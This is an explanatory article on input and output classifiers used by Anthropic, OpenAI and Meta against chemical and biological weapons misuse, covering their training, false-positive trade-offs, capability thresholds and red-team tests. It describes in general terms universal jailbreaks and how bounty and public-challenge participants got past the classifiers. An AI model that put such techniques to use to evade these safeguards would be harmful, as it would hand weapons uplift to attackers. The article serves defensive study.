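# The adoption of input and output classifiers against biological and chemical misuse of AI

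## How classifiers guard a chatbot, and what a capability threshold is

Input and output classifiers are separate AI models that developers run alongside a chatbot to block requests and answers that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. An input classifier checks a user's message before the chatbot answers and can block it. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the chatbot is still writing it, and can stop it partway. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both began using such systems against weapons misuse in 2025, and other developers have since adopted versions of them.

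Classifiers are one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure against misuse. Developers also vet some of their customers, search past conversations for abuse and train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Much of this work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biology usually takes priority because a biological attack could do the most harm. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a company's own policy, at which the company has promised to protect a model more heavily. Companies have tied their strongest safeguards to these thresholds.

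### A request through a guarded system

When a user asks a chatbot about a virus, an input classifier scores the message on whether it seeks restricted information. If the score is too high, the user gets no answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the Anthropic paper that set out the design, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made their input classifier by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples until it does one narrow job well.

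A message that passes the input classifier reaches the chatbot, which is also trained to refuse and should decline openly dangerous requests. Much of biology is less clear-cut. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the model handles such cases by giving the general public a high-level explanation but withholding step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting.

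The output classifier then checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. Chatbots write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most products show the tokens as they appear. A classifier that waited for the finished answer would either delay every reply or act after the user had read the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained theirs to estimate, after each token, the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T, where y = 1 means that the whole answer is harmful, the estimate after the first k tokens is p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k). Training compares the estimate at every position k with the label of the finished answer and adds up the errors, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. The system halts the reply once the estimate passes a fixed cut-off. In one variant, the researchers used the highest estimate so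 far instead of the latest one, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. The output classifier checks what the chatbot produces, however innocently the user phrased the request, while the input classifier can catch attempts to disguise the exchange from the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" image from accident research: each layer has holes, and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up.

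Real-time classifiers have to be fast and cheap to run, because they check ordinary traffic while users wait. Offline monitoring checks conversations after they end, so it can use larger models and spend longer on each exchange. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that it performs better for this reason, though it cannot intervene immediately. It is used to measure how often people get past the real-time classifiers, to collect new attacks as training data, and to find out how many harmless users the classifiers have blocked. In a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, a small model scans the logs and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. In OpenAI's system, a blocked response triggers automated review and, where needed, review by a person, who can suspend the account or, in extreme cases, notify the police.

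Developers add classifiers to chatbots that already refuse harmful requests mainly because refusal training has proved easy to get around. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that effective jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to disregard its restrictions, were publicly known for most AI models of the time when classifiers did not protect them. A separate classifier forces the attacker to defeat more than one model with the same prompt. It is also easier to change than the chatbot. Anthropic expected that it could often repair a weakness in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, without altering the chatbot, and it can lift some blocks for a vetted laboratory while leaving them on for everyone else.

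### Recall, precision and false positives

A classifier can miss harmful items or block harmless ones, and three measures describe how often it does so. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that it blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked or flagged items that are harmful. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

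Precision depends on how rare harmful requests are, which the developer does not control. A hypothetical service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

| Hypothetical day | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 40,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,959,900 |
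| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier blocks about 40,095 conversations, and 95 of those blocks are correct. Its precision is therefore 95 ÷ 40,095, or about 0.24%, which means that more than 99 of every 100 blocks are mistakes. The number of harmful conversations is invented, but the false-positive rate is close to a measured figure. Sharma and colleagues found that one version of their classifiers raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

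The false-positive rate matters most in this example. Perfect recall would add five catches a day, while halving the false-positive rate would spare some 20,000 people a wrongful block. The rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for even half of the blocks to be correct. A classifier can therefore be excellent at detecting weapons questions and still block too many harmless ones for a public product. Sharma and colleagues accordingly required a low false-positive rate for deployment, along with low running costs and replies that start without delay.

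The same numbers explain why offline monitoring comes in stages. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 40,095 flagged conversations, one day's flags would take over 3,300 hours to read. Suppose instead that a stronger model checks them first, keeps 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest. About 90 harmful and 400 harmless conversations remain, a precision of roughly 18%, and a small team can read 490 conversations. (The second model has to make different mistakes from the first for this to work, which is a generous assumption when both come from the same developer.)

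An average over all traffic also doesn't show that false positives affect some users more than others. Most people never ask a chatbot about virology, while a biologist may do so all day. In one Anthropic test, researchers quickly retrained a classifier to resist newly discovered attacks, and its false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed the rise to more blocking of general biology and thought that adding harmless biology to the training data would probably help. Even before the retraining, the rate was more than forty times the 0.4% in the example above.

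### Dual-use biology, uplift and universal jailbreaks

Biologists run into classifiers more often because their field is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. A model that can reason about biological data or guide a laboratory experiment can speed up vaccine design, but OpenAI warns that the same abilities could help people with little expertise recreate a biological threat. No filter can separate these uses by subject alone. When Anthropic prepared its classifiers for deployment, it sorted uses into the prohibited, the clearly permissible, and a middle group that might be legitimate but was also relevant to the threats it was concerned about. It created exemptions for organisations with a real need to work in the middle group, subject to checks on their legitimacy, security and record of compliance.

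Developers want to prevent uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from a model over other available tools. If a search engine or a library would have served a user just as well, the model has added little. By mid-2025 the concern was known as "novice uplift", and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI worried its upcoming models might give dangerous abilities to people with little or no scientific training.

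Sharma and colleagues set three conditions for a model to give a non-expert significant uplift. Its information must be reliably correct, because a novice cannot check it. It must help with the great majority of the questions that come up along the way. Its answers must be detailed and specific, because general knowledge would not be enough. A jailbreak that works once, on one question, does not meet any of these conditions very well, but a universal jailbreak can meet all three because it is a prompting strategy that defeats a system's safeguards on most questions in a domain.

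This is why developers worry less about single facts than about guidance that continues for weeks. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that weapons work requires a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails, so a novice would need help repeatedly. The company assumes in its planning that this would mean dozens of queries over weeks or months. It says its strongest protections are not meant to stop someone from extracting one commonly available fact, although they often do.

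If the assumption holds, it helps the defender considerably. If one dangerous question in ten gets past the classifiers at random, and a project needs 30 good answers, the chance that all 30 questions get through at the first attempt is one in 10³⁰. A persistent user would try again, but every failed attempt leaves a record for the offline monitors. This calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because the failures are no longer independent and a strategy that works for one question works for most of the others. Developers therefore give particular attention to this kind of attack and use red-teaming, in which they authorise people to try to defeat the safeguards to find weaknesses.

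The assumption may not hold, because someone might get a full plan out of a model in a short session and then carry it out alone over several months. Anthropic raised this possibility itself, said it could not confidently judge how likely it was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It also conceded that its protection is weaker where an attacker needs only a little guidance. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter because the company keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid instructing attackers. The secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves a central premise of the design dependent on the developer's word and on experts whose full advice is not public.

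### Capability thresholds

Classifiers cost money and obstruct some legitimate users, so a developer needs a rule, called a capability threshold, for when a model is dangerous enough to justify them. Anthropic describes its thresholds as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a stated level of ability, stated protections must follow. The companies write these rules, run the tests and judge the results themselves.

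Anthropic's threshold for weapons assistance was called CBRN-3. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025, a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". According to an appendix, Anthropic compares how far would-be attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise, would get using the model with how far they would get using the online resources of 2023.

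The equivalent level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is High capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means that help counts as uplift only to the extent that the person could not have got it otherwise, in this case from the tools available in 2021. Both thresholds concern people with basic technical training, but OpenAI's leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and refers to creating a threat, while Anthropic's also mentions deploying one.

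Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. If so, staff test the model with its safety training removed, because refusals could hide what it can do. They then write a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the evidence shows that the model is far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of stronger security and deployment safeguards. If these are not ready, it must find an equally protective interim measure or withdraw the model.

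OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen beforehand as a warning sign. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials, before it recommends whether to treat the model as High. A High model may not go to outside users until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the full board can reverse.

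Neither document requires classifiers. ASL-3 calls for protection that is "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, with several layers of defence, red-teaming and quick repairs. OpenAI lists automatic blocking of unsafe requests and responses, along with refusal training and identity checks, as examples of safeguards that might work, and warns against treating them as a checklist. A threshold therefore obliges the company to achieve a result, and both companies chose classifiers as the means.

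A company can also apply safeguards before it has found that a model is dangerous. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, it treated the model as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out the need for it. Tests of dangerous ability are hard to interpret when a model is near the threshold, and under a rule of this kind that uncertainty is itself a reason for safeguards.

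Companies write these rules themselves and can relax them. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and this put the world at serious risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, but requires the company to admit the change publicly, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. The companies also rewrite the documents. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May, so the CBRN-3 wording above comes from an earlier version. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a new model had met the Critical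 threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High, and would therefore need stronger safeguards.

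## From general moderation tools to a weapons-specific prototype, 2022 to early 2025

Before 2025, the classifiers AI companies offered for chatbots were mostly general moderation tools. They screened for problems such as hate, sexual content and self-harm. Some also had a category for weapons, but others did not. In January 2025 Anthropic described a prototype that screened only for weapons information. It used several of the same techniques as the moderation tools, but it was designed to resist people who would spend days trying to defeat it.

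### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is an online service that scores text for harmful content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the classifier behind it. The classifier covered five categories of unwanted text: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The most severe forms of the first three had their own labels, making eight in total, none of which concerned weapons.

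The team started from a small GPT model and trained it on public datasets, text that real users had sent to OpenAI's models, and synthetic examples generated by GPT-3. The main obstacle was that harmful text is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so people labelling random prompts would have spent nearly all their time on harmless ones. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the examples that people label next. They mixed random prompts with ones the classifier had scored highly and ones it had scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. About 40% of the examples they chose this way fell into at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

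Synthetic text helped where real examples were scarce, but adding a large volume of unreviewed synthetic examples made the classifier worse. Some versions also reacted to the subject of a sentence and ignored what the sentence said about it. They could rate the phrase "all immigrants" alone as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. To correct this, the team wrote templates that attached the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as blankets, so that neither the insult nor the group was enough by itself for a hateful rating. A weapons classifier has a similar difficulty with the names of pathogens and chemicals, which appear in both dangerous requests and ordinary homework.

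The endpoint checked a text only when an application submitted it with an access key. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection in German newspaper comments, used the June 2024 version, which returned a score and a true-or-false verdict for each of eleven categories. There was still no category for weapons. The application's developer decided whether to call the service and what to do with the verdicts. That suits a company that wants to keep abuse off its own website, but it offers little protection against a malicious customer, who can leave the check out or ignore the result.

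### Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 as an alternative to such tools. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that the existing services were poor guards for a chatbot because they did not distinguish between a user asking for something and a chatbot supplying it. They added that each service enforced one fixed policy and used small models, and that outsiders could not retrain the services.

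The Meta team fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) to read a list of forbidden categories along with a conversation. The model replies "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories that the text violates. It can check a user's message or a chatbot's answer, depending on its instructions, and an operator can change the categories without retraining it.

To train and test Llama Guard, the team took 13,997 opening prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic and had a Llama model write the answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled each prompt and answer. One of the six harmful categories, "Guns & Illegal Weapons", listed biological agents and chemical weapons as examples alongside explosives. It contained 166 of the prompts and 222 of the answers, between 1% and 2% of the data. The team set aside a quarter of the data for testing,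 which left roughly 125 prompts for training Llama Guard on all weapons, from handguns to pathogens.

Llama Guard still did far better on weapons than OpenAI's service. Inan and colleagues used a score that combines precision and recall over all cut-offs and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. In the weapons category, Llama Guard scored 0.798 on prompts and 0.716 on answers, while OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.035 and 0.060. Random guessing would have scored about 0.02 and 0.03. The endpoint did hardly better than that because it had no weapons category, so the comparison is mostly evidence of a gap in coverage. Llama Guard's result rests on some 40 weapons prompts, which the same red team had labelled, and the test did not involve people trying to deceive it. Inan and colleagues warned that an attacker's text might manipulate Llama Guard, since it is also a language model.

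Meta gave mass-casualty weapons their own category in Llama Guard 2, whose licence is dated April 2024. The category, "Indiscriminate Weapons", covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as high-yield explosives. It comes from a list of hazards by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page lists the same category for the next version. Whoever ran the chatbot chose whether to use either classifier. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the operator assembles the prompt, decides whether to check inputs or outputs, and can rewrite the categories.

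### Written rules and synthetic data

Anthropic wanted a safeguard it could apply to its models if they crossed its threshold for weapons assistance. Sharma and colleagues first considered training the chatbot itself on attacks that had succeeded. In preliminary experiments, this training did not carry over reliably from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to computer code. They also gave a general-purpose model written instructions to act as a classifier and had outsiders attack it. They settled on fine-tuned classifiers because further training could repair weaknesses systematically and a specialised model could be cheaper to run. Other researchers had studied a classifier for the narrow subject of bomb-making in 2024.

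The method begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The term comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier technique for training chatbots on written principles. In the chemical weapons version, the forbidden list covers obtaining, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on their sale. The much longer permitted list includes school chemistry, cleaning products, soap-making and food preservation. It also includes crimes such as phishing, because these classifiers were meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

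The permitted list helped stop attacks as well as spare harmless users. Including training examples based on it improved robustness by over 40%, because of how the researchers set the cut-offs. They limited how many harmless requests the system could block, then chose the cut-offs that caught the most attacks within that limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry blocks too many harmless requests, so the designers have to raise the cut-off, which lets more attacks through.

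The researchers then turned the lists into training data. They asked a helpful-only model, one without refusal training, to write questions in every category and to answer them in harmful and harmless ways. Another model removed any refusals. Data quality mattered a great deal, as at OpenAI, and Sharma and colleagues described removing refusals and off-topic answers as crucial.

The researchers then augmented the data by producing many altered copies of each example that kept its meaning. They translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the background instructions given to the chatbot, and rewrote some examples in the style of known attacks. For the prototype, they added automated red-teaming, in which a helpful-only model read descriptions of known attack techniques and invented new attacks for the classifiers to learn from. They later dropped this source from the version for chemical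 weapons because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the distinction.

OpenAI had searched its users' traffic for rare examples. Anthropic's method did not depend on finding real weapons requests, and even the ordinary harmless questions came from contractors rather than customers. If a new threat appears, the researchers can amend the rules and generate new data without collecting any by hand. But the classifiers learn from a language model's imitation of how an attacker would write, so only tests with real people could show whether the imitation was good enough.

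### How the two classifiers learn

The input classifier works by predicting the next word. A template describes what counts as harmful, presents the user's message and ends with an unfinished sentence. The model's prediction of how that sentence continues is the verdict. This format makes good use of what a language model has already learned, and in tests it was more accurate than the main alternative for both classifiers.

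The output classifier has to score every token while the chatbot is still writing, so the researchers gave it a value head, a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state after each token into a number. The classifier can reuse its earlier calculations and process only the newest token each time, which makes continuous checking practical. The researchers accepted some loss of accuracy because the value head made it simpler to show users an answer as it appeared.

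Training minimises a quantity called the loss. If p_k is the estimated probability, after k tokens, that the whole answer is harmful, then for an answer of T tokens the loss is

L = λ · L_NTP(t₁, …, t_T) + Σ_{k=1}^{T} L_BCE(y, p_k)

The second term, L_BCE, is the main one. It is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p_k when the complete answer is harmful (y = 1) and −log(1 − p_k) when it is harmless (y = 0). If the answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Because the sum runs over every position, the loss is larger when the model recognises harm late. The first term, L_NTP, is a language model's ordinary next-token prediction error. It is there as regularisation, to limit overfitting to the narrow task, and λ sets its weight.

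Many harmful answers begin with the same harmless words as innocent ones, but in training they are labeled "harmful" from the first token. Cross-entropy is still lowest, on average, when p_k matches the true share of answers with that opening that end up harmful. A well-trained classifier should therefore give low scores at first and higher ones as the evidence builds up.

The variant that uses the highest score so far can be unstable if training relies on it from the start, since only the single highest-scoring token then receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues solved this by blending that maximum with the current score. If s_k is the score at token k alone, they used

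p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s₁, …, s_k)

and raised ω steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Every position gets a correction early on, and by the end the classifier is practising the task it will perform in use.

A classifier that scores well on complete answers could still stop a harmful answer too late. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to attack prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When only the output classifier had caught an answer, they cut the text at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and used a language model to check whether the fragment was already harmful. The model flagged 117 fragments as harmful, so the system stopped too late in 1.17% of attempts.

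### The invited test

The first large test with people ran for about two months through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for reporting security flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built. Their task was to get detailed answers to ten CBRN questions, chosen so that the answers would not themselves be hazardous. The programme offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

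The researchers graded each answer against a checklist of facts that a helpful-only model usually provided for that question. An answer counted as a success if it earned half of the helpful-only model's average score. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the most successful participant succeeded on six across all of their reports.

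Anthropic summarised this as a failure to find any universal jailbreak, which is fair by the stricter standard but less clearly so by the looser one. A universal jailbreak does not have to work on every question, and nine reports yielded answers with half the detail to at least seven questions out of ten. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that the highest-scoring participants had mostly exploited the grading, and believed that many of these participants' answers were much less useful than the scores implied. But participants earned the reward once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

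The researchers estimated the figure of over 3,000 hours from usage logs, which they adjusted using the hours that some participants reported. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they cautioned that self-reporting may have inflated it. The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. Participants got half-detailed answers to the easiest one in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four.

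A programming error made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. Investigation showed that the classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag.

The prototype's greatest weakness was that it refused too many ordinary requests to be sold as a product. The researchers had set it up for maximum robustness, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot service. The test showed that classifiers could resist skilled attackers for a long time when there was no limit on how much other traffic they blocked.

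Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed by replaying a sample of the participants' prompts. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against the normal chatbot with its refusal training. Adding the input classifier brought the rate down to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. (The starting rate was low because many participants had changed the meaning of a question in order to get it past the classifiers.)

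The researchers used a simple model to translate the results into uplift. They assumed that every step of a weapons project must succeed, and that a novice succeeds at a step 95% of the time with full guidance and 50% of the time with partial guidance. They also assumed that the classifiers leave an attacker with full guidance on 60% of steps and partial guidance on the rest. Under these assumptions, the classifiers lower the average chance of success per step from 95% to 77%, and the chance of completing a 50-step project from about 8% to about two in a million. The researchers presented this as an illustration, which is appropriate because the steps of a real project are not independent and a novice who goes wrong can ask again.

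### A version that could be deployed

The improved version was meant to keep the protection without the refusals. Sharma and colleagues wrote the constitution for chemical weapons, added the list of permitted topics, expanded the training data and reset the cut-offs. They also switched to building the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, taken before any safety training, because that training affects what a model treats as harmful. A safety-trained model might treat every discussion of explosives as forbidden, for example, when the rules concern only chemical weapons.

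They tested this version with automatically generated attacks of kinds they had left out of the training data. With only its ordinary refusal training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 14% of the attacks. With the classifiers in place, the system stopped all but 4.4%. They also compared the fine-tuned version with three classifiers that relied on written instructions to the larger Sonnet model. It stopped more attacks than any of these, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less.

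The 0.38-point rise in refusals on real traffic amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Sharma and colleagues noted that it was not statistically significant. The sample is large enough to rule out anything close to the prototype's 44%, but the exact figure remains uncertain.

The classifiers hindered chemists more than other users. In 1,000 real chatbot conversations about harmless chemistry, the chatbot itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on a standard set of exam-style chemistry questions and 26% on graduate-level ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at advanced chemistry to distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones.

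Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computing an answer. They based this on Anthropic's prices and the length of real conversations, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The input classifier therefore processed about 97% of the tokens and accounted for nearly all of the extra cost. An increase of almost a quarter is a serious expense for a company that answers millions of questions a day, and Anthropic later found cheaper designs.

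### The public challenge

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons. The challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, which participants had to pass in order. Sharma and colleagues counted 13,960 users, who spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it. They based their main analysis on the 339 users who passed at least the first question. Those users spent about 3,700 hours in total.

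Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak, another had come close, and the other two had used methods that did not meet its definition. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 partway through, and it paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic estimated that the four had spent an average of 50 hours each and that none had needed fewer than 33. These figures are a useful measure of the effort a skilled attacker needed, but they cover only the people who succeeded. The other 335 averaged about ten hours each, so most of them probably stopped well short of 33 hours. The challenge cannot show how many would have succeeded if they had all continued for 50 hours. It also lasted only a week, which favoured people with a lot of free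 time.

A strategy that worked on most of the questions did not automatically solve the rest. Participants who had answered seven needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. This feedback made the challenge easier than a real attack, because a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to test each answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also made the challenge easier by leaving the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they were discovered.

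Anthropic also argued that successful attacks produced poorer answers. Across the eight questions, the answers that passed averaged about 4.8 points, compared with about 7.0 for a helpful-only model. Anthropic acknowledged that participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. This weakens the evidence, because their scores may understate what they could have extracted. On the second question, their answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model's, at 4.8 against 4.4.

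### From the tests to production classifiers

The classifiers' best results came from different systems. One withstood thousands of hours of attack, and another increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

| | Invited test | Automated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons, ten questions | Chemical weapons, ten questions | Chemical weapons, eight questions |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | Generated attacks | 339 people who passed the first question |
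| Outcome | No report answered all ten | 4.4% of attacks succeeded | Four people answered all eight |
| Harmless requests | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 points more refusals | False-positive rate above Anthropic's later production target |

The system that kept out the invited participants was unusable, and the one with few false positives was tested only against generated attacks, which cannot adapt to a defence as a person can. Sharma and colleagues also applied their improved methods to the broader constitution from the invited test. The resulting classifiers stopped more of the participants' recorded prompts than the prototype had, though the researchers noted that nobody had written those prompts to defeat the new version. The classifiers' false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone.

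The classifiers that Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic said that they might be less robust as a result. Much of its testing before the release concerned biology, while the public challenge and the automated test had dealt with chemistry.

The 50-hour figure also cannot be applied to another set of questions, because answers to some questions in the invited test were far easier to extract than others. An attacker needs answers to the questions that a particular weapon raises, which may not be the ones a company chose to test. If those questions are among the easy ones, the protection is weaker than the average suggests.

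Participants in early 2025 also had little experience with classifiers, which few chatbots used at the time. Anthropic expected attackers to develop techniques for bypassing systems guarded by classifiers and defenders to improve in response, but did not claim to know which side would gain more.

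## Anthropic deploys classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May 2025. It deployed classifiers against biological weapons with Opus 4, the stronger model, and released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, a standard it had first described twenty months earlier.

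### The commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was already using a classifier when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic noted in that document that its public chatbot, its service for software developers and its distribution partners all used a model to identify harmful prompts and answers. That general check belonged to ASL-2, the baseline level for the models of the time. (Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.)

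For ASL-3, Anthropic promised to supplement refusal training with "classifiers or similar technologies" that would detect attempts at catastrophic misuse. It would also keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users, and fix new weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. Before any release, world-class experts would have to attack the system for many dozens of hours on each topic and fail to get information that significantly enabled a catastrophe. Anthropic thought these conditions might start to matter within a year or two, and it committed to delaying a model if the safeguards were not ready.

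Anthropic released a new version of the policy in October 2024, along with a plan for the ASL-3 safeguards. The plan had four layers, which were access controls, real-time classifiers for prompts and answers, slower monitoring, and procedures for finding and repairing jailbreaks. If Anthropic could not repair a jailbreak at once, it would change the chatbot's standing instructions to reinforce the restrictions in the meantime. Anthropic called the plan non-binding, but all four layers were in place when Opus 4 came out. By then the policy required robust protection without prescribing classifiers, so it had become less specific about method even as the engineering plan became more detailed. In a 2026 review, Anthropic nevertheless said that it had developed input and output classifiers to comply with ASL-3.

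Anthropic decided to turn on the safeguards before it had finished testing Opus 4. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to remain under ASL-2, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the higher protection even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before a model required them, and to start refining them early because it expected the first version to be imperfect.

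### The decisions on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but can't confirm that it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models includes an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only ordinary internet resources, while the other groups could also use one of the models with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

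The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 1.53 times. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and all the participants still made critical errors, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

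The trial's small size supports that caution. Each average had a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points, and the uplift figure depends heavily on how a handful of people in the control group performed. If they had averaged 20%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of 3.15. Sonnet 4's uplift would have exceeded 2.8 only if the control average had fallen below 15%, which is also within the margin. The trial also could not have shown that a model had reached the upper level, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control average.

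Other evidence also suggested that Opus 4 posed more risk than Sonnet 4. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned each model over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They noted some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models made critical errors that would have prevented many real attackers from succeeding. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

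Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in its case for Sonnet 4. The uplift trial used an earlier snapshot of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision. For both models, it gave its decision-makers the scores achieved by any snapshot during training, which guarded against relying on one that happened to do badly.

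Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company could not rule out that the model could help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon. He gave the example of someone like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

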